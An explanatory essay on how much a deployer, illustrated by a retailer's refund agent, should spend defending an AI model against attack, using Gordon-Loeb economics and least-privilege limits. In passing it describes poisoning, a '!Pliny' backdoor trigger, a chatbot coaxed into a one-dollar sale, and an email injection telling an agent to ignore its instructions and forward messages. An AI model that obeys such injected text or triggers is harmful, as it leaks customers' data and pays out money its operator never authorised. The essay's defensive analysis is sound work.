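# How much deployers of AI models should spend on integrity assurance

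## What integrity assurance is and what a deployer can buy

Integrity assurance is spending meant to ensure, and to show, that an AI model behaves as its operator intends even when somebody attacks it. Most organisations that face this expense did not build the model they depend on. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, clinic or shop, that uses a model in its own product or operations, and the developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. How much a deployer should spend depends on economics as well as technology, because a successful attack also harms people who had no say in the budget.

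Suppose an online retailer with a few dozen staff has bought an AI agent that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and limits placed around it, the tools it can use (here the order database and the refund function), and the environment it runs in. The retailer is the deployer. It has probably never spoken to the model's developer, because it bought the agent from a software vendor that built a customer-service product on the model.

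### How an attacker could turn the agent

Poisoning means planting harmful material in the data a model learns from or looks things up in. Developers gather much of their training data from the open web, so anyone who can publish there can try it, though they can't know whether the material will get past the developer's filters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to corrupt models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The retailer is also vulnerable through the help pages, product descriptions and perhaps customer reviews where its agent looks up answers. A supplier, a reviewer or a resentful employee could slip a false returns policy into any of these, and the retailer would then pay refunds it did not owe. If the planted text misdescribed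 a product, that would harm customers too.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data, but an intruder at the developer could also replace the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, with a corrupted set. Banerjee describes one backdoor that arose by accident. The developer of Grok 4 trained it on posts from the social network X, which included a lot of safeguard-breaking text by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Users could then remove the model's safeguards by typing "!Pliny", and the developer's customers could not have prevented the backdoor.

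Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely to plant a backdoor deliberately, with insiders and terrorist groups some way behind. They leave ordinary criminals off the main list because ransomware and data theft pay better. Their analysis focuses on the most advanced models and government users. For a retailer, their ranking suggests that a backdoor would most likely be a by-product of an attack on a bigger target, and would reach every other deployer of the same model at the same time.

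Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, need no such preparation. The attacker is simply a customer typing into the chat window. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, cites a car dealership whose website chatbot agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar after visitors coaxed it (CoSAI, 2026). A customer could similarly talk the retailer's agent into refunding an order that arrived intact. The retailer bears that loss, but a customer who coaxes dangerous advice out of the same agent may hurt a stranger.

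With prompt injection the instructions sit in material the model reads, and the model obeys them against its operator's wishes. Anthropic's example is an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The retailer's agent reads emails, attachments and reviews all day, so anybody who can send it text can attack it, and the likeliest victims are other customers, whose names, addresses and orders sit in the database the agent can search. (The vocabulary varies. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" for the case where the user types the attack.)

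An attacker can also target the software around a model instead of the model itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five allied agencies, describes an organisation that connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and gives the component broad access without a proper review. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent still relies on permissions it checked only at start-up, moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

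### Two meanings of integrity

Banerjee and Aarne use "integrity" as computer-security specialists do, alongside confidentiality and availability. An AI system has integrity if it is free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its behaviour. Poisoned training data and backdoors violate integrity. The one-dollar Tahoe incident was not an integrity violation, because visitors only talked to the dealership's model and did not alter it.

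Vassilev and colleagues instead define an integrity violation as an attacker forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. They list prompt injection as one way to do this. They put getting around an owner's restrictions on a system's use in a separate class, misuse. Under their scheme, a customer who tricks the agent into giving a refund has violated its integrity, while one who extracts instructions for making a poison has misused it.

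The widest sense of integrity assurance is the practical one for a deployer, so it includes jailbreaks of both kinds. The retailer cares whether the agent does its job under attack, whatever the route, and the same filters and limits on the agent's powers often protect against several attacks. Integrity assurance does not cover errors that no attacker caused, such as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A tribunal ordered the airline to honour the discount, but the remedy for the error would have been better accuracy testing. The case still matters to the retailer, because a firm held responsible for its chatbot's errors may also be held responsible for what an attacker makes the chatbot say.

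### What the retailer can buy

The purchases come roughly in the order below, from choosing a supplier to living with the product.

1. Checks on where the model and its data came from. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a guide that the country's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies of seven other countries, treats data, models, software, hardware and outside services as separate links in the supply chain. A retailer that rents an agent never handles the model's files. It can ask the vendor how the developer guards its training data against tampering, and it can write audit rights and a duty to report incidents into the contract. A deployer that downloads a model can go further and verify the file's digital signature, though a signature proves only that the file matches what the publisher released. The retailer's own help pages are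 short enough for a member of staff to read through. CPO Magazine made the same distinction in reporting on US government data-security advice: screening every item is not feasible for data on the scale of the web, but it is for small, single-purpose systems.

2. Scans for backdoors. Two different products go by this name. One inspects a model file for malicious code, which matters to firms that download models, since New Zealand's NCSC reports that attackers keep uploading booby-trapped files to popular sharing sites. The other looks for triggers the model has learned, and for that the examiner needs the weights; Banerjee and Aarne doubt that prompting a model from outside will uncover a backdoor. A developer that sells access to its model keeps the weights to itself. The retailer cannot buy this second kind of scan unless it moves to a model it runs itself.

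3. Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, in which the firm pays people to attack its system before anyone else does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises doing this in a sandbox, an isolated copy where a successful attack does no damage. Developers test their models, but they have never seen this retailer's refund tool or its returns policy. Only the vendor or the retailer can test the combination.

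4. Filters on what goes in and what comes out. An input filter looks for text that resembles an attack. An output filter blocks a reply or an action that breaks a rule, such as a message containing another customer's address. Control is shared here. Microsoft tells its cloud customers that security duties generally lie with whoever performs the task, but that an AI provider may offer some controls as settings, and for a small firm buying a filter may amount to finding the right setting and switching it on. Training the model itself to recognise injected instructions, which Anthropic does, remains the developer's job.

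5. Restricted permissions. The retailer can cap the size of a refund, require a member of staff to approve anything larger, send money only to the card that paid, and let the agent see no orders except those of the customer it is talking to. The system should check each request afresh, since the single check at start-up is what undid the organisation in the Australian scenario. Given a product with the right settings, the retailer needs no help from the developer for any of this. It pays mainly in staff time and slower service.

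6. Logging and repair. The retailer can keep records of every refund and every tool the agent used, store them where the agent cannot alter them, and practise switching the agent off. It may be able to return to an earlier configuration and to recover some of the money. If the fault lies in the model, only the developer can retrain it, and the retailer's remedy is to change models.

7. Outside certification, where an independent body examines a product or a firm against a published standard and vouches for the result. This purchase serves the "to show" half of integrity assurance. According to CPO Magazine, the advice in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, is to buy only from model providers that can produce formal certification. For the retailer a supplier's certificate stands in for checks it cannot make itself. How far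 it can rely on one depends on what the examiner tested, and a certificate for the model would not cover the retailer's own refund settings.

Measurements of how much protection each of these brings have given uneven results. The division of control is clearer. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that gets past a customer chatbot's defences and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model's developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the company hosting the model is responsible for the infrastructure. The firm that built the application, here the retailer's vendor, is responsible for the filters and the controls on data access. The deployer is responsible for the policy that decided what the chatbot could reach at all. The AI Controls Matrix divides control more finely, with 247 control objectives spread over five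 roles, including the AI customer, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model* (2026).

A small deployer fully controls its agent's permissions, its own documents and records, and its choice of supplier. It can also commission tests and perhaps adjust filters. It can buy almost nothing that directly protects against poisoned training data and backdoors, but it can pay more for a careful supplier, if it can tell which suppliers are careful, and limit the damage a corrupted model could do. A large deployer that runs its own copy of an open model has more controls and more work to do.

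### How much to buy

The guidance is much better on what to do than on how much of it to do. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) build on earlier work there that condensed 7,741 recommendations in 52 documents to 258. They concede that even the shorter list is not tailored to a firm's size, sector or use. New Zealand's NCSC leaves each organisation to set priorities by its own risk assessment, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because it depends so heavily on context. A retailer with no security staff could therefore work through such lists without learning when it had done enough.

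Economics offers a stopping rule. It starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a successful attack in a period multiplied by the loss the attack would cause. Spending on defence lowers the probability, or the damage, or both, and the first measures usually achieve more than the later ones. The marginal rule is to go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. With figures picked for easy arithmetic:

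- A firm faces a 10% chance a year of an attack that would cost it $100,000, so its expected loss is $10,000.
- A first $2,000 of defence cuts the chance to 5% and saves $5,000; a second $2,000 cuts it only to 4% and saves $1,000.

The firm should buy the first package but not the second, and accept the remaining expected loss of $5,000 a year. Buying both would bring its total cost to $8,000, compared with $10,000 for buying neither, so a vendor who shows that a whole security programme "pays for itself" has not shown that its last part does. The same rule applies to dividing money among purchases. If another dollar on filters would save less than another dollar on refund approvals, the firm should move money from filters to refund approvals.

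This calculation leaves several things out. The retailer does not know that its probability of loss is 10%, and may learn this only by being attacked. Attackers choose their targets, so the probability can depend on how the retailer's defences compare with other firms'. A 1% chance of losing $1 million also has the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing $100,000, but the first is worse for a firm that the larger loss would close. Turning the marginal rule into a budget requires an assumption about how fast the probability falls as spending rises, and economists of information security have derived a spending limit that holds for a wide range of such assumptions.

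The right amount to spend also depends on whose losses are counted. If an injected instruction makes the agent send out a list of home addresses, the retailer counts its legal bills, its refunds and the customers who leave. It has no financial reason to count what identity thieves later take from the people on the list, unless a court or regulator makes it pay. The amount that is rational for the retailer to spend may therefore be too little to protect everyone else.

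## The case for spending a limited fraction of the expected loss

The spending limit comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which analyzes how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. Gordon and Loeb found that, under two broad families of assumptions, the answer is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. They had ordinary computer break-ins in mind, but the argument needs only a probability of loss, the size of the loss and a way to reduce that probability by spending money. It applies equally well to a retailer whose AI agent a fraudster might trick into paying undeserved refunds.

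### The model

Their firm decides once, for a single period, how much to add to the security it already has. Four symbols describe its position:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing.
- L, the loss, is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anybody attacks at all. A chatbot open to the public will certainly attract someone who tries, so for the retailer L is simply the damage.
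- z is the extra spending, in dollars.
- S(z, v), the breach function, is the curve that gives the probability of a successful attack for each level of spending.

Gordon and Loeb assume that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable whatever the firm spends, and that a firm that spends nothing keeps its original vulnerability, so S(0, v) = v. They also assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it, and that enough spending brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes without reaching it.

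The expected loss before any spending is vL. Spending z saves [v − S(z, v)] × L and costs z, and the firm wants the gap between the two to be as large as possible. Calculus puts that point where

−S′(z, v) × L = 1

Here S′ is the slope of the breach function, or the change in breach probability per extra dollar. The left side is therefore how much the last dollar reduces the expected loss, and the equation expresses the marginal rule. If the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

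Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which considers only the expected loss. They think this is reasonable for modest losses but unrealistic for catastrophic ones, and they note that a risk-averse firm should spend more, though they don't work out how much more. They also acknowledge that the model ignores losses that fall on other people and assumes that attackers don't react when the firm improves its defences.

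### The retailer's budget

The simplest breach function in the paper is S = v/(az + 1), where a measures how much a dollar of defence achieves. Its slope is −av/(az + 1)², so the first-order condition becomes avL/(az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives the best budget:

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer has a 20% chance a year of a successful attack that would cost it $150,000. Suppose also that a is 0.0005 per dollar, so the first $2,000 of defence halves that chance. The expected loss is $30,000 a year and avL is 15, whose square root is 3.873, so the retailer should spend (3.873 − 1)/0.0005, or $5,746 a year. The table compares that budget with others.

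| Spending a year | Chance of a successful attack | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $2,000 | 10% | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| $4,000 | 6.7% | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| $5,746 | 5.2% | $7,746 | $13,492 |
| $8,000 | 4% | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| $11,036 | 3.1% | $4,603 | $15,639 |

The last row shows the 37% ceiling. A retailer that spent up to the ceiling would be safer than one that spent $5,746, but about $2,150 a year worse off, because the extra $5,290 removes only $3,143 of expected loss.

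Total cost hardly changes near the optimum, so a firm can misjudge its inputs somewhat without losing much. If the retailer thought its risk was 10% when it was really 20%, it would spend $3,477 and be only $939 a year worse off than with perfect knowledge. The best budget would be $6,954 if a were half as large and $4,477 if a were twice as large. These figures all assume a particular shape for the breach function, and a mistake about the shape can be far more expensive.

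For this breach function, the optimal budget is at most 25% of the expected loss, below the 37% ceiling. The optimal share is (√x − 1)/x, where x = avL, and it peaks when x is 4. With the retailer's value of a, the peak comes at an expected loss of $8,000 and a budget of $2,000. The retailer's expected loss is $30,000, so it should spend 19%. If that loss quadrupled to $120,000, its optimal budget would rise to $13,492, only 11% of the loss.

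The first dollar spent saves avL dollars, which is less than a dollar whenever the expected loss, vL, is below 1/a, here $2,000. A shop whose agent only answers questions, with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, has an expected loss of $1,000. Its first dollar would save only 50 cents, so it should spend nothing beyond the protection it already has.

The 37% figure comes from letting the breach function fall faster. Gordon and Loeb's full first class of functions raises the divisor (az + 1) to a power β of at least 1. The highest possible share is then (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1, about 30% when β is 2, and rises towards 1/e, or 36.8%, as β grows. Their other class of functions has the same upper limit.

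*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that must defend the AI it deploys, and its formula contains the same square root. For each unit of AI in use, the best spending on defence is √(λθ) − 1, where λ is the size of the loss from a breach and θ is the capability of the AI. If λθ is below 1, the firm spends nothing. Using the retailer's 15 as λθ gives 2.9 units of defence per unit of AI. An agent four times as capable would need 6.7 units, because in this model a more capable system needs more defence to keep the chance of a breach the same.

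### Systems too weak to be worth defending

Gordon and Loeb's second class of breach functions is S = v^(az + 1), where the vulnerability v is raised to a power that grows with spending z. With the retailer's value of a, the first $2,000 squares the probability of a breach. This cuts a probability of 0.2 to 0.04 but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.98, so the same spending reduces the risk proportionally less when the system is more vulnerable.

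The best budget is now

z = ln(avL × ln(1/v)) / (a × ln(1/v))

where ln is the natural logarithm and the first dollar saves avL × ln(1/v) dollars. With L still $150,000, the retailer at v = 0.2 should spend about $3,960. At v = 0.9 it should spend about $37,200, which brings the probability down to 12.7%. The budget goes on rising to about $53,000 at v = 0.965, close to the 37% ceiling, and then collapses. At v = 0.99 the first dollar saves only 75 cents, and the retailer should spend nothing, although its expected loss is $148,500.

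Gordon and Loeb describe a firm trying to sell a business unit. So many employees and contacts know about the plan that it is almost public, and watching all of them would cost more than the secrecy is worth. They advise managers to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. A model that almost anyone can jailbreak resembles the firm's secret, because there are countless ways to phrase a request and blocking one leaves the rest open. On this reasoning, the retailer should stop paying for better resistance to jailbreaks and either accept the loss, withdraw the agent or reduce L by limiting what a fooled agent can do.

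That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of curve. With the same a, L and v = 0.99, the optimal spend under the function v/(az + 1) is $15,234, which cuts the probability to 11.5%. The curves differ in whether they assume that a defence stops the same share of attacks however weak the model behind it is. A check that compares every refund with the order database probably does, because it works the same way whether or not a customer has fooled the agent. Instructions telling the agent to ignore manipulation probably do not, since a model that is easy to fool is also bad at following them. Gordon and Loeb had no data to decide between the curves, which they chose partly for their simplicity.

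The definition of v also matters. If "success" means getting the agent to write a rude poem, v is close to 1 for almost any public chatbot, but the loss is close to zero. The retailer's 20% is the chance of an attack that costs it $150,000.

Even a fairly robust model can be very vulnerable over a year. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and 500 people try, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. Halving the success rate per attempt lowers that yearly probability only to 91.8%, and halving it again lowers it to 71.4%. The second halving achieves more than the first, which contradicts Gordon and Loeb's assumption that each dollar does less than the one before. This happens because their model allows for only one loss a year, so successes after the first don't count. If every success costs the retailer another refund, halving the success rate halves the expected loss, and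 spending on defence is justified again. The retailer should count refunds for small repeated frauds and use the yearly probability only for a single large loss.

### Where the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling only for their two classes of function, and left open whether it held for every curve that met their assumptions. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, published by Willemson in 2006, showed that it does not. Willemson considered threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough. His curve is v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete safety and k, which must exceed 2, sets how sharply early spending reduces the risk. If $30,000 would remove the retailer's risk altogether and k is barely above 2, the best budget is almost $15,000, half the expected loss.

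A curve that reaches zero breaks one of the original assumptions. Willemson fixed this by changing the curve beyond the best budget so that it approaches zero without reaching it, which leaves the best budget unchanged. He also showed that if a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness is dropped, k can fall towards 1, and the share of expected loss worth spending then rises towards 100%. When k is 1.1, that share can reach 79%.

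Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who had departed further from the original model. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) summarises Hausken's results for other curves, including the S-shaped logistic curve, on which spending achieves little until there is enough of it for the defence to begin to work. On curves like these, the best budget can jump from zero to a large amount and can exceed 37% of the expected loss.

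The most common exception for a small firm may be a new fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security in place and faces no such cost. Suppose instead that the retailer must pay $8,000 a year for an approval system before any other spending has a benefit. Its best total budget rises from $5,746 to $13,746, or 46% of its expected loss, but it is still $8,508 a year better off than if it did nothing. A retailer that applied the 37% rule mechanically would reject this purchase.

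According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the mathematicians Baryshnikov, in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012), and Lelarge, in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), independently found a condition that guarantees the ceiling. The breach function must be log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Both of Gordon and Loeb's classes meet this condition, but Willemson's curve does not, because the dollars just short of complete safety remove a growing share of the remaining risk.

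Lelarge's proof starts with R, the expected loss that remains once the firm has spent its best budget z. On a plot of the logarithm of the expected loss against spending, the tangent at z has slope −1/R by the first-order condition, and log-convexity means that it never rises above the curve. At zero spending, where the expected loss is vL, this gives vL ≥ R × e^(z/R). The share of the expected loss that the firm spends, z/(vL), is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R). This bound is never more than 1/e, which it reaches only when the firm's spending equals the remaining expected loss.

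Krutilla and colleagues call log-convexity a necessary condition for the rule, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. A curve that isn't log-convex can still give a small budget. For example, if complete safety cost the retailer $80,000 and k were 3, Willemson's function would give a budget of $4,575, about 15% of the expected loss.

Whether AI defences meet the condition depends on how they combine. Lelarge shows that it holds when a firm can buy any amount of each protection on a list, starting with the best value, and the protections work independently, so that each multiplies the remaining probability by its own factor. A cap on refunds and a filter on incoming messages come close to this. Logs do not, since they do little until the retailer also pays somebody to read them. Two filters that rely on the same underlying model may also fail on the same attack, which makes the second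 worth less than its test results suggest.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ignores these conditions when it applies the rule to the budget for controlling what AI agents do, which includes staff to review their actions and "circuit breakers" that halt them. It recommends adding up the expected harm from all the agents' actions, spending no more than a third of the total, and treating anything above that as over-insurance. But reviewers and monitoring systems have fixed costs of the kind that can push a sensible budget past a third. The book is more convincing when it warns that a firm unable to reconstruct what its agents did cannot estimate their expected harm, and so cannot tell whether it is overpaying. For the retailer, a complete record of refunds is the cheapest way to improve its guesses at v and L.

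The rule's defenders accept the counterexamples. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper on using the model in practice, concedes that the ceiling can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold. Willemson's follow-up paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, argued that the original assumptions also lacked a condition on how the vulnerability left after spending depends on the vulnerability before it. Gordon (2025), in *Risk Matters*, wrote that there is "no definitive answer" to how much an organisation should invest, though he still recommends the model as a framework. He adds that attackers and defenders who both use AI are now adapting to each other faster.

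Even so, the rule works fairly well as a rough check on a budget. A vendor who quotes the retailer $25,000 a year against an expected loss of $30,000 should have to explain which of the rule's assumptions fails. There might be a large fixed cost, or the product might remove almost all of the risk. If neither is true, the retailer is probably overspending.

### Spending over time

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm decides once how much to spend on security, but security wears out gradually. Krutilla and colleagues treat protection as an asset that loses a fraction of its value each year and ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. For the breach function v/(az + 1), the best stock of protection is (√(avL/(r + δ)) − 1)/a, where r is the yearly return the firm could earn elsewhere and δ is the fraction of protection that wears out each year. Gordon and Loeb's formula is the case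 where r + δ equals 1, as when protection lasts exactly one year.

If the retailer's defences lose 40% of their value each year and its money could earn 10%, it should hold $8,954 worth of protection. Maintaining that level costs only $3,582 a year and reduces the chance of a successful attack to 3.7%. Staff training and a well-designed approval process may last like this, but the original formula is better for a filter subscription, which does not.

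Attacks also tend to arrive in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) extends the model to allow for this. It uses a Hawkes process, in which each attack raises the rate of further attacks and the rate then falls back towards normal. The firm can change its spending at any moment, but its protection depreciates and hurried spending costs extra. In the paper's main example, a firm faces about 60 attacks a year, each with a 65% chance of success and an average loss of $10,000. With no added protection, its expected loss is $395,000 a year. The best plan reduces this to $142,000, not counting the spending itself.

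The best plan varies spending over time, raising it when a burst of attacks begins and letting it drift back afterwards. Its net benefit is up to 15% higher than that of the best constant rate when the firm starts with almost no protection, and 2.6% higher when it starts well protected. Callegaro and colleagues also tested a plan fixed in advance for a firm that knows the average number of attacks but ignores the bursts, and the reactive plan beat it by only 0.04% to 0.6%. Most of the advantage over a constant rate must therefore come from spending heavily at the start, when protection is low and each dollar has the most effect.

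Clustering also affects the amount less than it first appears. Callegaro and colleagues find that a firm should spend substantially more when attacks cluster more tightly, but their two cases also differ in the number of attacks, with about 61 expected in the first year in one and about 33 in the other. When they hold the average number constant, the clustered case calls for only slightly more spending. Planning from a quiet period is the expensive mistake. A firm that budgeted for 27 attacks a year, the rate between bursts, gave up between 7.6% and 11.4% of the benefit if it started unprotected.

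For the retailer, this suggests buying the basic protections early and counting attempted frauds over a period long enough to include a bad month. A small reserve to spend after an attack is worth having but adds little. The calculation assumes that losses in a burst are no larger than at other times, and that the firm cares only about its average loss. A retailer that could survive one loss of $150,000 but not two in the same month has a reason to spend more than any of these formulas gives.

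## The case for limiting what the model can do

The Gordon-Loeb model calculates how much a firm should spend to make an attack less likely, assuming that the damage from a successful attack is fixed. A deployer can often reduce the damage instead. If the retailer's agent can refund at most $5,000 a day, a fraudster who fully controls it can steal no more than that each day. Some researchers conclude that most deployers should set limits like this before paying for a model that is harder to fool.

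Raff, Benaroch and Farris make this argument in the most detail in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). They call a model robust if an attacker cannot easily subvert it. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the finished model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. It makes these mistakes because it can't use weak statistical clues that help an ordinary model guess correctly but that an attacker can fake. The paper is mostly about classifiers, such as spam filters and fraud detectors, which sort inputs into categories, so not all of its conclusions apply to a refund agent.

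### Which attacks call for a robust model

Raff and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's aim and knowledge. Besides poisoning, they consider inversion and evasion. In inversion, someone queries a model until its answers reveal the training data or make it possible to copy the model. Evasion means disguising an input so that the model misjudges it, and its nearest equivalents for a language model are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and has its training data, a grey-box attacker knows some of the details, and a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers.

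For the average company, they rate every white-box attack impractical, because someone with that much access has easier ways to do harm. An intruder who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis, for example, can edit the medical record instead of altering the scan. They think inversion can be prevented without a robust model, mainly through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model's answers reveal little about any one person. They also rate poisoning unrealistic, which leaves black-box and grey-box evasion as the realistic reasons to buy robustness. They cite an experiment in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

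These ratings fit AI agents less well. The poisoning rating is based partly on the view that an attacker would have to alter a lot of data, but Anthropic's researchers needed only 250 documents. Attackers can also get white-box access easily when a deployer runs an open model, because they can download the same model and practise on it. Raff and colleagues also left attacks carried out without algorithms out of their case studies, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist posts. A customer who talks the retailer's agent into a refund needs no algorithm either. The ratings therefore probably understate how common hostile inputs are for a public chatbot.

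### When robustness pays

Raff and colleagues compare the cost of errors under an ordinary model and a robust one. Their printed equations contain slips (one omits a factor, another has a minus sign where a plus belongs), but the condition is easy to derive. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are hostile, z the accuracy given up for robustness, and m the cost of a hostile error as a multiple of an ordinary one. Suppose that the ordinary model falls for every hostile input, and that the robust model errs on hostile inputs only as often as on others. Measured in ordinary errors, the average cost per input is

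ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + pm

robust model: (1 − A + z)(1 − p + pm)

The robust model is cheaper when

z < pmA / (1 − p + pm)

If hostile and ordinary errors cost the same, m is 1 and the condition is z < pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces 1% hostile inputs, the loss in accuracy must be less than 0.95 percentage points, so its robust replacement must stay above 94.05%.

Training costs make the test harder to pass. Suppose robustness adds $50,000 to the training bill and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and each error costs $10. The robust model then saves a net 4.5 cents per decision, so the firm needs about 1.1 million decisions to recover the $50,000.

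The assumption that all errors cost the same matters a great deal, however. A bank that lends to the wrong person by mistake can often recover the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error caused by a hostile input costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the tolerable loss of accuracy rises from about 1 point to about 48, and a model that was right less than half the time would still be the better choice. At that ratio, even a model that stopped only one hostile input in ten would justify giving up about 10 points. Raff and colleagues accept that robustness may be worthwhile when the two costs differ by orders of magnitude. Their advice to most firms therefore holds only if hostile inputs are rare or a successful one does little damage. Limiting what the model can do can reduce that damage. If the limits cut the cost ratio from 100 to 5, the tolerable loss of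 accuracy falls to 4.6 points.

The retailer doesn't train its own model, so its costs are different. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 19% of prompt injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models, all without extra safeguards. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks had been tuned against one of its older models. If the more resistant model costs the same and works as well, the retailer should choose it, but should not rely on its resistance. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four other models and found that crafted attacks succeeded 79% to 91% of the time on average, depending on how the agent was set up.

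### Changing the system around the model

Raff and colleagues recommend a digital signature on each training example and its label to counter poisoning, so that the firm can detect later tampering and return to a clean version. They recommend an offline archive and a watermarked working copy to counter data theft. To counter evasion, a firm can require an account or a credit card before the model will answer, add hand-written rules, or retrain often enough that old attacks stop working. It can also check a random sample of decisions to estimate p. If staff examine 300 randomly chosen refunds and find no fraud, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its refunds are fraudulent.

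Raff and colleagues test this advice on eight cases. In the case with the largest losses, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and collected $77 million on false invoices. They think fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key, would have protected the office better than a more robust face recogniser. Their clearest case for robustness is the antivirus product Cylance. Its makers had to distribute it to customers, so anyone could work out which text it associated with safe programs and add that text to malware. Most of the cases were academic demonstrations or responsible disclosures, not crimes, so they are better evidence of possible remedies than of how often attacks happen.

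Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for governments, for banks and others from whom an attacker could gain a lot, and for commercially successful firms that supply models to other firms. This list includes the developer of the retailer's model but not the retailer itself. Organisations on the list should catalogue the plausible attacks on each model, make the riskiest models more robust and change the procedures around them. Other firms should plan for robustness in the long run, because attacking the model becomes the easiest route once they have closed the others.

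OpenAI gives similar advice for agents. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a human customer-service worker. Employers expect customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so they use ordinary software to limit the refunds the worker can give. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss the most developed attacks because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

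The security principle behind such limits is least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines as giving an entity the minimum privilege its function requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested this principle against prompt injection by running agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The kernel refused any call to a tool the agent had not been given. Across 249 simulated banking and office-chat cases, attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent had every tool and 7% when it had only the tools its task needed. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, which could be chance because there were only 37 tasks.

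Alhindi tested one small, old model and took each agent's permissions from the benchmark's solutions, which is a best case. Every attack that still succeeded used only tools the task required, and about half used the payment tool to send money to the attacker. An agent that pays refunds needs its refund tool, so the retailer also has to limit how much the agent can pay and to whom.

Requiring a human to approve each action does not set a limit on what the model can do. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems that let AI agents trade options, 13 of which could make trades with no ceiling on the loss. Two of those 13 were brokers' products that already required the customer to approve every order.

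### Why better AI can lead a firm to use less of it

Sukwoong Choi, of the University at Albany, considers a further choice, which is how widely to use AI at all. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm chooses its deployment α and its defence d to maximise

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the capability of the AI, μ is how well the firm is organised to use it, and λ is the size of the loss from a breach. The first term is the value of the AI, and the second is the growing cost of fitting it into more of the firm's work. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment α and falls with defence d, and λαθ is the damage. Choi assumes that damage grows with capability because firms give more capable systems wider access and more authority before their controls are ready.

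The best defence is the amount given earlier for each unit of AI, multiplied by deployment:

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

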